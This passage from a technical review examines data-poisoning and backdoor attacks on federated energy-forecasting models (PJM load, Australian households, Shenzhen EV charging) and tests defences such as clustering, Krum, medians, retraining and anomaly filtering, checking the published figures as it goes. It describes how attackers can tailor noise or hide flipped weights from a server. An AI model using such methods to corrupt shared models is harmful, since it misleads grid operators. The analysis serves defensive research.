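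The last row is hard to reconcile with the method, which assumes that compromised clients are a minority. At 50%, there are five attackers and five honest clients. If k-means separates them correctly, the clusters are the same size, and the server has no basis for keeping the honest one. An error of 2.71% means that the server kept the honest cluster anyway, perhaps because the order in which the program lists the clusters settled the tie, or that the clusters did not match the two groups. The researchers' plots of the defended runs stop at 40%, and the 50% results should not count as evidence that the defence can withstand attacks by half the clients.

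The distance test in step 4 also gives less protection than it seems to. If nine honest clients have average weights of 0.01, 0.02, up to 0.09, k-means can split them into the lowest four and the highest five. The cluster centres, 0.025 and 0.07, are 0.045 apart, and no client is more than 0.02 from its own centre. The clusters therefore pass the test as distinct, and the server drops four honest clients even though nobody has attacked. In one dimension, k-means clusters nearly always pass this test. They fail only if a client lies far out on the side away from the other cluster. Dropping some honest clients did little harm here because the remaining ones held data from the same region.

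A single average can also hide an attack. Two weights of 0.5 and −0.5 average zero, and multiplying both by −1 leaves that average unchanged. The server can detect flipped weights only to the extent that their average differs from zero. An attacker who knew the rule could change many weights a lot and adjust a few others to restore the average. Shabbir and colleagues tested attackers who knew nothing about how the server combined the models, which is a reasonable first test but an easy one for the defence.

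### When honest clients differ

*Securing Intelligent Networks* (Manzoor, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, reports an experiment with more varied PJM data, in which each of nine clients had the load of a different part of the grid. After 30 rounds of FedAvg with no attack, seven clients had forecast errors between 2.5% and 4.1%, while client 6 had 12.4% and client 7 had 15.7%.

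Manzoor responded by clustering the clients by forecast error and training a separate model for each cluster. The first split put clients 6 and 7 in one cluster and the other seven in another. A defence would separate two attackers from seven honest clients in the same way, but clients 6 and 7 were customers with unusual load. A server that dropped them would have given them a model trained without their data. After further regrouping, the errors for clients 6 and 7 fell to 2.6% and 4.4%. Manzoor reports that the average error fell from 5.17% to 2.83%, but the nine errors in the thesis's table average 5.78% before and 3.14% after. The published averages look like sums over nine clients divided by ten.

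In another of Manzoor's experiments, with ten varied PJM clients and again no attacker, federated averaging gave an average error of 79.1% after 100 rounds, compared with about 3.1% for clients that trained alone. The clients' loads ranged from a few thousand megawatts to around 50,000, which may explain much of the failure. A defence that only restored the accuracy of plain averaging would still leave these clients with much larger errors than if they had trained alone.

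However, shared training can work across different places. Zuo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Learning Framework with Knowledge Distillation*, forecast the load of six European countries an hour ahead. Without an attack, the average error was 0.28% when each country trained alone and 0.15% with FedAvg, though the largest errors were slightly worse with FedAvg, averaging 9.5% against 8.7%. All six countries' data were scaled by the same procedure before training.

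### Medians, signs and Krum

Other server-side defences change the averaging step less than clustering does. *Fed-SAD* screens client load-forecasting models by similarity and distance, and reports high accuracy with and without malicious models. Shabbir and colleagues say that it compares models using Gaussian functions, so it may struggle with models that do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

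*Secure Federated Learning for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* instead has clients send only the sign of each proposed parameter change. A client proposing a change of −1,000 then has no more influence than one proposing −1. This limits the damage from extreme updates, but a client trained on false readings can still push every parameter in the wrong direction with as much influence as an honest client.

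The more general rules come from research on "Byzantine" clients, which may send anything. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), about small federations of hospitals, gives standard definitions. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of malicious clients to tolerate. The geometric median is the set of parameters with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

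Krum selects one client's complete update. For each of the n clients, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, then keeps the update with the lowest total. Suppose five clients send −1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and f is 1. Krum compares each value with its two nearest neighbours and selects 1.0, which has the lowest total, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The total for −1 is 7.61. The median and the trimmed mean also give 1.0, while the ordinary mean gives 0.66.

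But the client at 1.3 may be an honest factory with an unusual load. All three rules ignore its value here as completely as the attacker's. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) reports that Krum assumes clients have similar data and becomes much less accurate when they don't. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) notes that Krum also requires an upper bound on the number of malicious clients in advance.

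*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that Krum's formal guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 clients, where f is the number of attackers, so one attacker requires five clients and two require seven. In a federation of only four clients, the median gives the same result as a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end, because both average the two middle values.

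Zuo and colleagues tested these rules on load forecasting with their six countries. In the fifth of ten rounds, the Belgian client added noise to its parameters, added 0.5 to each of them, or multiplied them all by 100. Multiplying by 100 made FedAvg's performance collapse, but Krum, the trimmed mean and a geometric median remained stable, even when the Belgian client repeated the attack for five rounds.

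When the Belgian and Bulgarian clients attacked together, the trimmed mean became clearly less accurate, while Krum and the median stayed relatively stable. This would happen if the server trimmed only one value from each end, because with two huge values at the same end, one would remain and dominate the average. Krum's stability here is somewhat lucky, since six clients are too few for its guarantee to hold against two attackers.

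These tests altered the parameters directly, and multiplying them by 100 produces an update that almost any rule would flag. The tests therefore show little about how the median or Krum would handle a client that trained honestly on flipped load data.

Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, found only small differences between the rules when four microgrids learned to respond to attacks on a grid rather than to forecast load. On the larger test grid, recall for attacks was 56.5% with FedAvg, 57.1% with both the trimmed mean and Krum, and 59.0% with the median. The median and the trimmed mean led to more false alarms than the researchers' own rule, which gives less weight to microgrids that often raise them. In one microgrid, the median led to 914 false alarms and their rule to 520.

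### Encryption hides the evidence

All these defences require access to each client's update. But a client's parameters can reveal some of its data, so a federation may hide individual updates from the server to protect privacy.

Clients can disguise their parameters by adding secret numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose clients A, B and C have parameters of 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, with C the attacker. A and B agree on 7, which A adds and B subtracts. B and C agree on 4, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 8.0, −2.1 and −5.0. These add up to 0.9, the true sum, so the server can calculate the correct average of 0.3. But it cannot detect that C's parameter is −1.0, and clustering the disguised values or taking their median would be meaningless.

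Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, poses a similar difficulty because sorting encrypted parameters or comparing distances takes much more computation than adding them. Rounding to 8 bits, as in CBAA-FedAvg, makes the messages smaller but does not hide their contents.

Manzoor points out that clustering clients by their forecast errors is compatible with encryption, because the server doesn't need to read the parameters. However, the clustering relies on errors that the clients report themselves, and a malicious client can report whatever error will place it in a chosen group. The errors are better evidence if another party can measure them on data it trusts.

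### Forecasting without a server

Shabbir and colleagues next asked whether changing the network could make such defences unnecessary. They compared federated forecasting with and without a server, using no anomaly detection in either case. They tested PJME and two other regional PJM series, COMED and one they label APE, apparently American Electric Power. They again made ten clients from each series and applied the flipping attack to the first.

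They tried three arrangements without a server. In a line, each client communicates with its neighbours in order. In a ring, the two ends of the line are joined and data travels in one direction. In a bus, each client sends its model to all the clients after it. Training ran for 30 rounds, with the same neural network and inputs as before.

According to the abstract, errors without a server were 0.48%, 4.29% and 0.702% for APE, PJME and COMED, compared with 6.07%, 18.49% and 10.19% with a server. The table below gives the published MAPE of the attacked client and its neighbour, client 2, and an average calculated from the published errors of the nine honest clients.

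| Series and clients | Server | Line | Ring | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE, attacked client | 6.07 | 3.48 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| APE, client 2 | 1.49 | 0.66 | 3.67 | 0.45 |
| APE, mean of honest clients | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| PJME, attacked client | 18.49 | 5.27 | 4.29 | 5.70 |
| PJME, client 2 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| PJME, mean of honest clients | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| COMED, attacked client | 10.19 | 4.88 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
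| COMED, client 2 | 3.95 | 1.31 | 2.65 | 0.58 |
| COMED, mean of honest clients | 1.81 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

All the figures in the abstract are for the attacked client. The first two come from the ring, but the third, 0.702%, is the bus result for APE, not COMED. The best COMED figure for that client is 3.98%, more than five times as high. In their discussion, Shabbir and colleagues give the same three numbers as results for the line and recommend it as the most robust arrangement, but the line's actual figures were 3.48%, 5.27% and 4.88%.

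The attacked client's error is also a poor measure of resilience. Shabbir and colleagues assume the attacker can alter the client's test data as well as its training data. If both are falsified, a low error means the model predicts false readings well. Flipping can also raise the percentage error without making the forecast worse in megawatts. On the short day from earlier, an error of 4 is 13% of the true peak of 30 but 40% of the flipped value of 10.

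The honest clients' errors are a better guide to how far the attack spread. On average, they were lower without a server in all three series, though the ring made almost no difference for APE. The line was best for APE and PJME, and the bus was slightly better for COMED. But in the ring, client 2, which was next to the attacker, had higher errors without a server. Its error was 3.67% for APE, compared with 1.49% with a server, and 1.29% for PJME, compared with 0.45%.

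With a server, the honest clients' errors also stayed low, averaging between 0.59% and 1.81%, compared with the 2.71% that Shabbir and colleagues give for the shared model without an attack. Under attack, the shared model had errors of 10.24% for APE, 15.28% for PJME and 8.63% for COMED. Its error for APE was higher than that of any individual client, including the attacked one. This is probably because the client errors are for local models, which had just trained on each client's own records. If so, a client that adjusts the shared model to its own data before using it may avoid most of the harm, but a new customer with no records would receive the damaged model.

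Some of the errors are too low to accept without further checks. Client 9 had an absolute percentage error (APE) of 0.0044%, which is less than 1 MW on a regional load that never fell below 9,698 MW. Such accuracy would be extraordinary for an hour-ahead forecast. The error may be this low because an input, such as the 24-hour average, included the hour the model was supposed to predict.

Without attack-free runs of the line, ring and bus, it is also unclear how much of their advantage is related to the attack. If each client in a line continues training the model it receives, the model goes through ten successive rounds of training, whereas a server averages ten models trained in parallel. The line could therefore have lower errors just because its models had more training, especially as all the clients hold data from the same region.

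The comparison also lacks clients that train alone. Another client's false readings could not affect them, and each PJME client had over 14,000 hourly readings, which is plenty for a small network. The errors of clients trained alone would show whether the line and the bus combine the benefits of shared training with resistance to attack, or whether their honest clients do well because they depend mostly on their own data.

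## Random and optimised noise from one household in a group

The flipping attack applies the same rule to every forecaster. An attacker could instead tailor the false readings to a forecaster's weaknesses. Sievers and colleagues measured the effect of tailoring by comparing random noise with noise that a neural network learned to produce. They studied single buildings rather than regional grids, and tested four defences that change how buildings combine or retrain their models.

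### Twenty buildings in pairs

The readings come from a public dataset of 300 households in New South Wales, Australia. Meters recorded each household's consumption and solar output every half hour from July 2010 to June 2013. Sievers and colleagues used 20 of these households and forecast three quantities: load, solar output, and net demand, which is load minus solar output. Only the load results apply directly to load forecasting.

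The researchers sorted the buildings into pairs at random and made one building in each pair the attacker. Each pair trained a shared model over three rounds of plain averaging, so the attacker supplied half of every average. They chose pairs as a stress test. As a result, half of all the buildings were attackers, a much larger share than one compromised meter in a city-wide federation.

The errors below are RMSE on normalised data for the ten buildings with clean records. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as with min-max scaling, an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the range of the series.

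### Random noise and learned noise

The random attack adds a separate number to each reading, drawn uniformly between −γ and γ, where γ is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 on the normalised scale. It does not change the weather and calendar inputs. In the published formula it does not change the targets either, so the attacker's model is trained to predict true loads from false readings.

Sievers and colleagues suggest that random errors may partly cancel when the server averages the models. They do not cancel within the attacker's own model, however. Noise makes the past readings less informative, so the model learns to rely on them less. For a straight-line forecaster, the slope shrinks by the factor

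V / (V + γ²/3)

where V is the variance of the true readings and γ²/3 the variance of the noise. If the true readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, V is 0.04. The slope falls to 57% of its honest value at γ = 0.3 and to 13% at γ = 0.9. Averaged with an honest partner's slope, the second figure gives 56%, so the shared model responds to changes in load only about half as strongly as it should.

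For the learned attack, Sievers and colleagues first trained a stand-in forecaster on clean data. They then trained a second network, the generator, to choose noise that would make the stand-in's forecasts as wrong as possible, with a penalty for large changes and the same limits as the random noise. They call the generator a generative adversarial network, but it lacks the discriminator that such a network normally includes to tell false data from real data. Its training therefore does not reward readings that look realistic.

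Learned noise can do more harm than random noise because it can push many readings in the same direction. Suppose it adds 0.3 to every input. The attacker's model learns to subtract 0.3, and the average of the two models subtracts 0.15. The honest building's inputs are true, so its forecasts are 0.15 too low at every hour. Random noise of the same size would make the forecasts less responsive without shifting them all one way. The networks in the experiment also use the weather and the time of day, and their errors rose by less than this example suggests.

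### Errors in the buildings with clean data

The table gives the RMSE of the honest buildings, with the increase over the clean model in brackets.

| Forecast and noise | No noise | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, random | 0.1154 | 0.1205 (4%) | 0.1312 (14%) | 0.1386 (20%) |
| Load, learned | 0.1157 | 0.1383 (20%) | 0.1456 (26%) | 0.1685 (46%) |
| Solar, random | 0.0673 | 0.0743 (10%) | 0.0845 (26%) | 0.0952 (41%) |
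| Solar, learned | 0.0679 | 0.0958 (41%) | 0.1309 (93%) | 0.1571 (131%) |
| Net demand, random | 0.1030 | 0.1101 (7%) | 0.1261 (22%) | 0.1308 (27%) |
| Net demand, learned | 0.1034 | 0.1297 (25%) | 0.1543 (49%) | 0.1312 (27%) |

The 131% increase in "global forecasting errors" reported in the abstract is for solar. The largest increase for load is 46%. Learned noise at the lowest level harmed load forecasts about as much as random noise at the highest, so an attacker who can tailor the noise needs only about a third of the amplitude.

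Net demand is the exception. Its error under learned noise fell from 0.1543 to 0.1312 when the noise limit rose from 0.6 to 0.9, which made it about the same as the error under random noise. Sievers and colleagues note the convergence without explaining it. The attackers' own error rose by 59% at the higher limit, more than twice the increase in the honest buildings, so the attack was still damaging but less of the damage spread. Perhaps the noise had become so large that the attackers' models stopped using the readings, as they would under strong random noise. The convergence could also be chance, since the published spreads measure variation across buildings, not across repeated runs with newly trained generators.

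Load and solar forecasts worsened by almost the same amount in the attacking and honest buildings. Learned noise at the highest level raised the load error by 48% in the attacking buildings and 46% in the honest ones, and the solar error by 128% and 131%, respectively. When two models are combined by a plain average, the attacker cannot confine the harm to itself or avoid it.

The published average load error under the strongest random noise does not match the separate errors for the two kinds of network tested. The published averages normally lie midway between the two networks' errors. For solar under the same noise, the errors are 0.094 and 0.097 and the average is 0.0952. For load, the errors are 0.122 and 0.125, but the published average is 0.1386. If the separate figures are right, random noise raised the load error by about 7%, not 20%.

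### Why solar forecasts suffered most

Sievers and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the series are. Solar panels in one region get the same sun and much of the same weather, so noise that makes one building's forecasts less accurate should do the same to its neighbour's. Household load depends on when the people in each home cook, wash and go out, so a pattern learned from one home carries over less well to another.

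Part of the difference arises because the increases are expressed as percentages of the clean error, which is much smaller for solar than for load. At the highest level of random noise, the error rose by similar amounts, 0.023 for load and 0.028 for both solar and net demand, although the percentage increases were 20% for load and 41% for solar. Learned noise produced a larger gap, with increases of 0.053 for load and 0.089 for solar. The explanation based on similar series is therefore needed mainly for learned noise, where it is most plausible.

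The choice of inputs may also have contributed. The researchers kept temperature, humidity, wind speed and wind direction, the four weather variables most strongly correlated with net demand. None of these measures sunlight or cloud directly, so the solar forecaster had to infer them largely from recent solar readings, the one input under attack. A forecaster that also received a cloud forecast might have lost less accuracy.

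### Mixture of experts

The two networks were a plain one, with two layers of 32 units, and a mixture of experts. The mixture has four small networks, called experts, and a gate that gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1 for every input. The weights add up to 1, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. If false readings mainly distort one expert and the gate gives that expert a weight of 0.1 on ordinary readings, only a tenth of its error reaches the output.

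Under the strongest learned noise, the load error rose by 38% with the mixture and 62% with the plain network. The solar error rose by 109% and 152%, respectively. Sievers and colleagues suggest that the mixture's greater capacity and its gate made it less sensitive to local corruption. Capacity is a doubtful explanation because the four experts have eight units each, or 32 in total, the same as one layer of the plain network.

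The design of the attack may explain some of the gap. The generator was trained against a stand-in forecaster that was nearly a copy of the plain network, also with two layers of 32 units, so its noise would naturally work best against that network. Under random noise, which favours neither design, the two networks had similar errors when the attack covered the whole day, and the plain network was slightly better for net demand. A fairer test would train a second generator against a mixture of experts.

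This cannot be the whole explanation, because the mixture also did better when random noise affected only certain hours. The load error in those hours rose by 5.5% with the mixture and by 21.8% with the plain network. A gate that receives the time of day can assign different experts to different hours, which may confine the damage to one expert.

### A backdoor between 10:30 and 12:30

For the backdoor, the attackers corrupted only training examples from four half-hours in late morning and around noon, to spoil forecasts for that period alone. The same group had tried this with random noise in *Security and Attacks on Federated Energy Forecasting* (IARIA *ENERGY 2025*), and found the noise effective for general poisoning but of limited use for backdoors.

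The table shows how much the honest buildings' errors rose at the highest noise level in the newer experiment.

| Forecast and noise | 10:30 to 12:30 | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Load, random | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| Load, learned | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| Solar, random | 17.6% | 16.9% |
| Solar, learned | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Net demand, random | 23.8% | 4.3% |
| Net demand, learned | 26.5% | 4.2% |

The backdoor had the effect on load forecasts that the attacker wanted, but the effect was modest. The 1.9% increase in error in other hours is hard to distinguish from chance, since two clean runs that should have been identical differed by 1.3%. Much of the harm appeared even at the lowest noise level, where random noise raised the load error in the chosen hours by 8.9%.

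Random noise was more effective than learned noise for load at every level, and for net demand at the two lower levels. This contradicts the abstract, which describes the learned attacks as "consistently more effective" for both poisoning and backdoors. The stand-in forecaster may be unreliable for the chosen hours because load varies so much between households.

For solar, the backdoor's effect spread well beyond its window. Under random noise, the percentage increase in error was almost the same inside and outside the window. The absolute increase was still larger inside, at 0.021 against 0.006, because solar output and its forecast errors peak around noon. The window's four half-hours cover roughly a sixth of the day's daylight, though only a twelfth of the full day. All hours also share the network's parameters, so a change that worsens the noon forecast can easily affect the one for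 2 p.m.

Sievers and colleagues report the same ranges of error across individual buildings for the backdoor as for ordinary poisoning. These figures cannot be right for both, because under random noise the average solar error during the backdoor window is 0.1380, which is above the range's maximum of 0.1158.

According to *Mind the Intention* (2026), which concerns forecasts used to run local distribution networks, researchers first studied backdoors in images and text, then in time-series classification, and only later in forecasting. It names *BACKTIME* (2024) as the first attempt to plant a backdoor in a forecaster. *BACKTIME* identifies the two main properties of such an attack as stealth (it should be hard to notice) and sparsity (it should alter little of the data).

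These attacks aim to make the forecast follow a false curve chosen by the attacker, rather than only to increase its error. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a method that does this at chosen future times while forecasts for unaffected periods remain highly accurate. On a weather dataset, its forecasts differed from the attacker's curve by 3.48 on average, compared with 23.22 for BACKTIME. The solar backdoor from the Australian experiment is cruder. An operator who tracks errors by hour would have a fair chance of noticing it from its spill-over, but backdoors in general do not have this weakness.

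### Four defences and their recovery rates

As defences, Sievers and colleagues tested larger groups, weighting by validation loss, local retraining, and all three together. The table gives each defence's recovery rate in percent, calculated from the published errors at the highest noise level. A negative rate means the defence increased the error.

| Attack, forecast and noise | Groups of five | Weighting | Retraining | All three |
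|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, load, random | 83 | 16 | 156 | 186 |
| Poisoning, load, learned | 98 | 92 | 125 | 137 |
| Poisoning, solar, random | 53 | 58 | 102 | 95 |
| Poisoning, solar, learned | 73 | 98 | 101 | 99 |
| Poisoning, net demand, random | 77 | 17 | 147 | 168 |
| Poisoning, net demand, learned | 65 | 86 | 148 | 167 |
| Backdoor, load, random | 108 | 10 | 128 | 185 |
| Backdoor, load, learned | 134 | −29 | 142 | 224 |
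| Backdoor, solar, random | 32 | 21 | 102 | 95 |
| Backdoor, solar, learned | 68 | 77 | 101 | 98 |
| Backdoor, net demand, random | 78 | −26 | 108 | 143 |
| Backdoor, net demand, learned | 70 | 22 | 113 | 140 |

Raising the group size from two to five cuts the attacker's share of the average from a half to a fifth. If harm were proportional to that share, the recovery rate would be 60%. The solar results are scattered around this figure, but the load results are well above it, and under the backdoor they exceed 100%, which means the model did better than the clean one. Dilution alone cannot do that. Larger groups probably also improve load forecasts when nobody attacks, because five homes provide more varied training data than two. A clean run with groups of five would have separated the two effects, but the researchers compared everything with clean pairs.

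The larger groups also reduced the number of attackers. With one attacker per group, 20 buildings include ten attackers when split into pairs but only four when split into groups of five. If ten of the 20 buildings were malicious in both cases, the average group of five would be half malicious, and dilution would offer no protection. The recovery rates therefore apply to an attacker who controls one building per group, whatever the group size.

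Weighting gives less influence to clients whose models have a high loss, or error, on validation data kept apart from training. It recovered 86% to 98% of the accuracy lost to learned poisoning, but only 16% for load and 17% for net demand under random poisoning. Sievers and colleagues suggest that random perturbations are harder to identify. A model that has only learned to rely less on past readings can still forecast passably from the weather and the hour, so its loss may not look unusual.

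The weighting did poorly against most of the backdoors, and in two cases it increased the error. A validation loss averaged over the whole day is a weak signal of a backdoor that affects only a twelfth of the day. Calculating the loss separately for each hour might help.

Sievers and colleagues define the method with a trusted validation set, but in the experiment the weights came from each client's local validation loss. A dishonest client could report a low loss or calculate it on data as false as its training data. A utility could instead hold its own trusted set if some customers agreed to share their readings. An unusual but honest home might still score badly on that set, much as unusual clients risk being dropped when a server clusters their models.

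### Does retraining beat a clean federation?

In local retraining, each honest building trains the shared model further on its own data for up to 50 passes. The load error after retraining was 0.1023 under random poisoning and 0.1027 under learned poisoning, both about 11% lower than the clean shared model's error. Sievers and colleagues conclude that retraining removes the malicious influence and corrects remaining errors in the shared model.

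The comparison is uneven because the retrained model is fitted to one building, while the clean baseline is a compromise between two. Sievers and colleagues do not report retraining the clean model without an attack, which would probably improve it as well. The difference between the two retrained models would be the harm that the attack still causes. The attack would still add about 0.008 to the load error if retraining without an attack gave an error of 0.095, but almost nothing if it gave 0.102.

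The reported results also lack a purely local model, although each building had about 36,800 half-hourly readings to train on. A defended federation is worthwhile only if it forecasts better than buildings that train alone.

The published errors suggest that the retrained models kept little from the shared model and were close to local ones. Before retraining, the solar errors were 0.0952 under random poisoning and 0.1571 under learned poisoning. After retraining, they were 0.0667 and 0.0666, and the net demand errors were both 0.0900. The retrained models performed almost the same regardless of how badly the attack had damaged their starting point.

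Sharing may still help somewhat. Under random poisoning, the load error was 0.0955 with all three defences combined, compared with 0.1023 with retraining alone. A better starting point for retraining could explain the lower error. The change in group size could also explain it, since the average would cover 16 honest buildings instead of ten, and the extra six may be easier to forecast. For solar, the combined defences did slightly worse than retraining alone, with an error of 0.0688 compared with 0.0667.

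The published numbers support the claim that retraining beats the clean baseline for load and net demand. For solar, the advantage is at most 2%, about the size of the differences between clean runs. None of the results shows that retraining removes all the harm from an attack, or that the buildings gained anything by joining the federation.

### More local training and fewer shared rounds

A related defence changes the training schedule so that clients train longer between averages. Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Federated Learning*, tested it at the University of Glasgow against model poisoning, not false readings. Ten clients shared hourly load data from PJM's COMED region, and the first client flipped the signs of some of its model's weights before sending them. Each client made about 1,000 passes through the data in total, and the researchers varied the number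 of passes between averaging rounds.

| Local passes per round | Shared rounds | Average MAPE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.1% |
| 3 | 333 | 45.4% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 7 | 143 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

An error of 92% is almost as bad as always predicting zero, which would give an error of 100%. The error in the last row is much lower, but still three times the 1.4% measured without an attack. The researchers also cut the data sent between each client and the server from 76,000 to 7,600 kilobytes.

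Manzoor and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. With fewer rounds, the attacker has fewer chances to send a false model. Longer local training also overwrites what the honest clients received, an effect called catastrophic forgetting that is usually unwanted in neural networks. Local retraining works by the same overwriting.

Another of their results complicates the first reason. In an earlier test with two local passes and 100 rounds, the attack raised the error to 92.2%. The table gives only 68.1% for two local passes and 500 rounds, although the attacker had five times as many chances to interfere. Either the two attacks differed or one of the figures is wrong. If both figures are right, most of the reduction in error came from the longer local training, because ten local passes over the same 100 rounds gave an error of 4.3%.

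The clients in this test all held data from one region. When clients have very different loads, their models diverge more the longer they train locally, so the averaged model may become less useful to each of them. The schedule that works best under attack could then perform poorly when there is no attack. Repeating every row of the table without an attack would show how much accuracy is lost to longer local training.

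### Keeping a personal model

Personalised federated learning makes the compromise between local and shared training explicit. In one common design, used by a method called Ditto, each client keeps its own model and pays a penalty for moving away from the shared one. With a single parameter, a client whose own data favour a value of 1 would choose v to minimise

(v − 1)² + λ(v − w)²

where w is the shared value and λ the strength of the penalty. The solution is

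v = (1 + λw) / (1 + λ)

Suppose an attacker has pulled w down to 0.75. With λ = 1, the client's own value is 0.875, so half of the error reaches the client. With λ = 0.25, the value is 0.95 and a fifth of the error does. At λ = 0, the client is safe from the others but learns nothing from them. λ therefore controls both how much the client gains from honest neighbours and how much it loses to dishonest ones.

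To avoid this compromise, a defence must treat the two kinds of neighbour differently. In *Personalized poison attack tolerant federated learning for residential load forecasting*, Mostafanezhad, Mohammadi and colleagues combine personal models with a distance-based defence. They report a 16% improvement for 16% more cost, better results than plain federated averaging, and half the computing time of Ditto. The improvement figure alone does not show how much of the gain comes from resisting poisoning and how much comes simply from fitting a model to each home.

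None of these defences checks the readings themselves. Retraining on falsified records does not help a building and may leave it with a worse model than the one it received. Yet the noise in the Australian experiment should have been easy to detect. With readings scaled from 0 to 1, random noise at the highest level would push a true reading of 0.2 below zero 39% of the time, and a household's consumption cannot be negative. Sievers and colleagues recommend adding anomaly detection to their defences but did not test it.

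## Filtering electric-vehicle charging records in Shenzhen

In *Federated Anomaly Detection and Mitigation for EV Charging Forecasting Under Cyberattacks*, Babayomi and Kim (2025) had each client run an autoencoder over its own records and replace the readings that looked abnormal before federated training began. They forecast the energy that electric vehicles draw from public chargers, which is only part of the load on a grid. A small group of chargers has much more erratic demand than a whole district, so the same filter may perform differently on ordinary load.

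### Three charging zones

The data come from three of Shenzhen's 331 traffic zones (102, 105 and 108), with each zone acting as one client. Each zone had 4,344 hourly readings from September 2022 to February 2023. Babayomi and Kim trained on 80% of each record and tested on the remaining 20%, about 870 hours.

This description matches a public dataset in *UrbanEV*, which Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) compiled from a phone app for finding chargers. The app listed which chargers were busy, and they estimated the energy by multiplying the busy time by each charger's rated power. A car may draw less than the rated power, so they also published a lower estimate based on 11 kW per car at direct-current stations.

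They had also replaced outliers, which they defined as readings below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than four times the gap between the two. For a station whose quartiles are 10 and 30 kWh, the upper limit would be 110 kWh. If Babayomi and Kim used this version, their "clean" data had already been filtered once, and the most extreme natural spikes had been removed before the data reached the autoencoder.

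The forecaster was an LSTM, a network that carries a set of internal numbers from one hour to the next. Gates learned in training control how much of the old numbers to keep and how much of each new reading to add, so a morning reading can still affect an evening forecast. The network received the past 24 hours of charging and produced one number, apparently the next hour's charging. Training took five rounds of federated averaging, with ten local passes in each.

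The researchers ran this forecaster on three versions of the data: clean, attacked, and attacked but then filtered. They applied min-max scaling separately to each zone and each version.

### From reconstruction error to a repaired record

The filter works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on normal data only. It encodes a sequence of readings through layers of 50 and 25 units, then rebuilds the sequence through layers of 25 and 50.
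2. Score each 24-hour window by its reconstruction error, the mean of (xₜ − x̂ₜ)², where xₜ is a reading and x̂ₜ the rebuilt value.
3. Calculate this error across the training data and take the 98th percentile, the value that only 2% of the errors exceed. This is the threshold.
4. Flag whatever has an error above the threshold.
5. Join flagged runs that are no more than two hours apart.
6. Replace each joined run with a straight line between the good readings on either side.

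This example shows the calculation with a window of six hours instead of 24. Suppose an attacker changes the fourth reading from 30 to 120 kWh, and the autoencoder, trained only on ordinary days, reconstructs the window as shown in the third row.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reading | 20 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| Recorded | 20 | 22 | 26 | 120 | 28 | 24 |
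| Rebuilt | 21 | 23 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 25 |
| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6,241 | 4 | 1 |
| After repair | 20 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 24 |

The mean squared error is 1,042. If the threshold is 9, the window is abnormal, and hour 4 is the only hour whose own error exceeds 9. Linear interpolation between 26 and 28 gives 27, so the repair cuts the error in that reading from 90 kWh to 3 kWh.

Babayomi and Kim don't explain how they identify a single false hour from a window's score. One false hour appears in 24 successive windows, which together cover 47 hours. If the filter flagged every hour in those windows, an isolated spike would produce 46 wrong flags. The published precision of 91.3% suggests that the filter scored hours individually, or that the false readings came in long runs.

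With the threshold at the 98th percentile, about 2% of normal data will be flagged by mistake, which would be 87 hours in one zone's full record. A 99th-percentile threshold would halve that number but miss more attacks. Peivand and Nosratabadi also set thresholds by percentile in their microgrid detector, but they combined four tests by a vote, so an alarm need not depend on one unusual score. Both methods require a reference period known to be clean, which an operator may not have.

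If the autoencoder's input is 24 hourly volumes, its narrowest layer, with 25 units, is wide enough to hold all of them, so the network could in principle learn to copy any window, including false readings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the limited range of the training data make copying harder, but a narrower middle layer might have left larger reconstruction errors at the spikes.

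### What a straight line can repair

For a run between good readings at hours a and b, the replacement at hour t is

x_a + (x_b − x_a) · (t − a) / (b − a)

Joining nearby runs helps when the filter catches only parts of a long attack. If the filter flags 10:00 and 13:00 but not the two hours between them, it replaces all four readings with values on a line between the 09:00 and 14:00 readings. This discards the two middle readings unnecessarily if they were true.

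The line can also start or end at a false reading that the filter missed. Suppose the true demand is a steady 20 kWh and an attacker changes four consecutive hourly readings to 80, 80, 80 and 50. If the filter flags only the 80s, the line runs from 20 to 50 and the replacements are 27.5, 35 and 42.5. These are closer to the true demand than 80 but still 75% too high on average.

Long gaps are a problem for linear interpolation even when the readings at both ends are correct. If demand is 40 kWh at 17:00 and 23:00 but reaches 70 kWh in between, interpolating between those two readings gives 40 kWh for the whole evening and misses the peak. Babayomi and Kim call interpolation a basic method and suggest more advanced reconstruction as future work.

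For ordinary load, *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) describes two simple checks. If a reading differs too much from its neighbours, the first check replaces it with their average, which for a single hour is the same as linear interpolation. The second compares a reading with the mean at the same time over recent days, which accounts for the usual evening peak.

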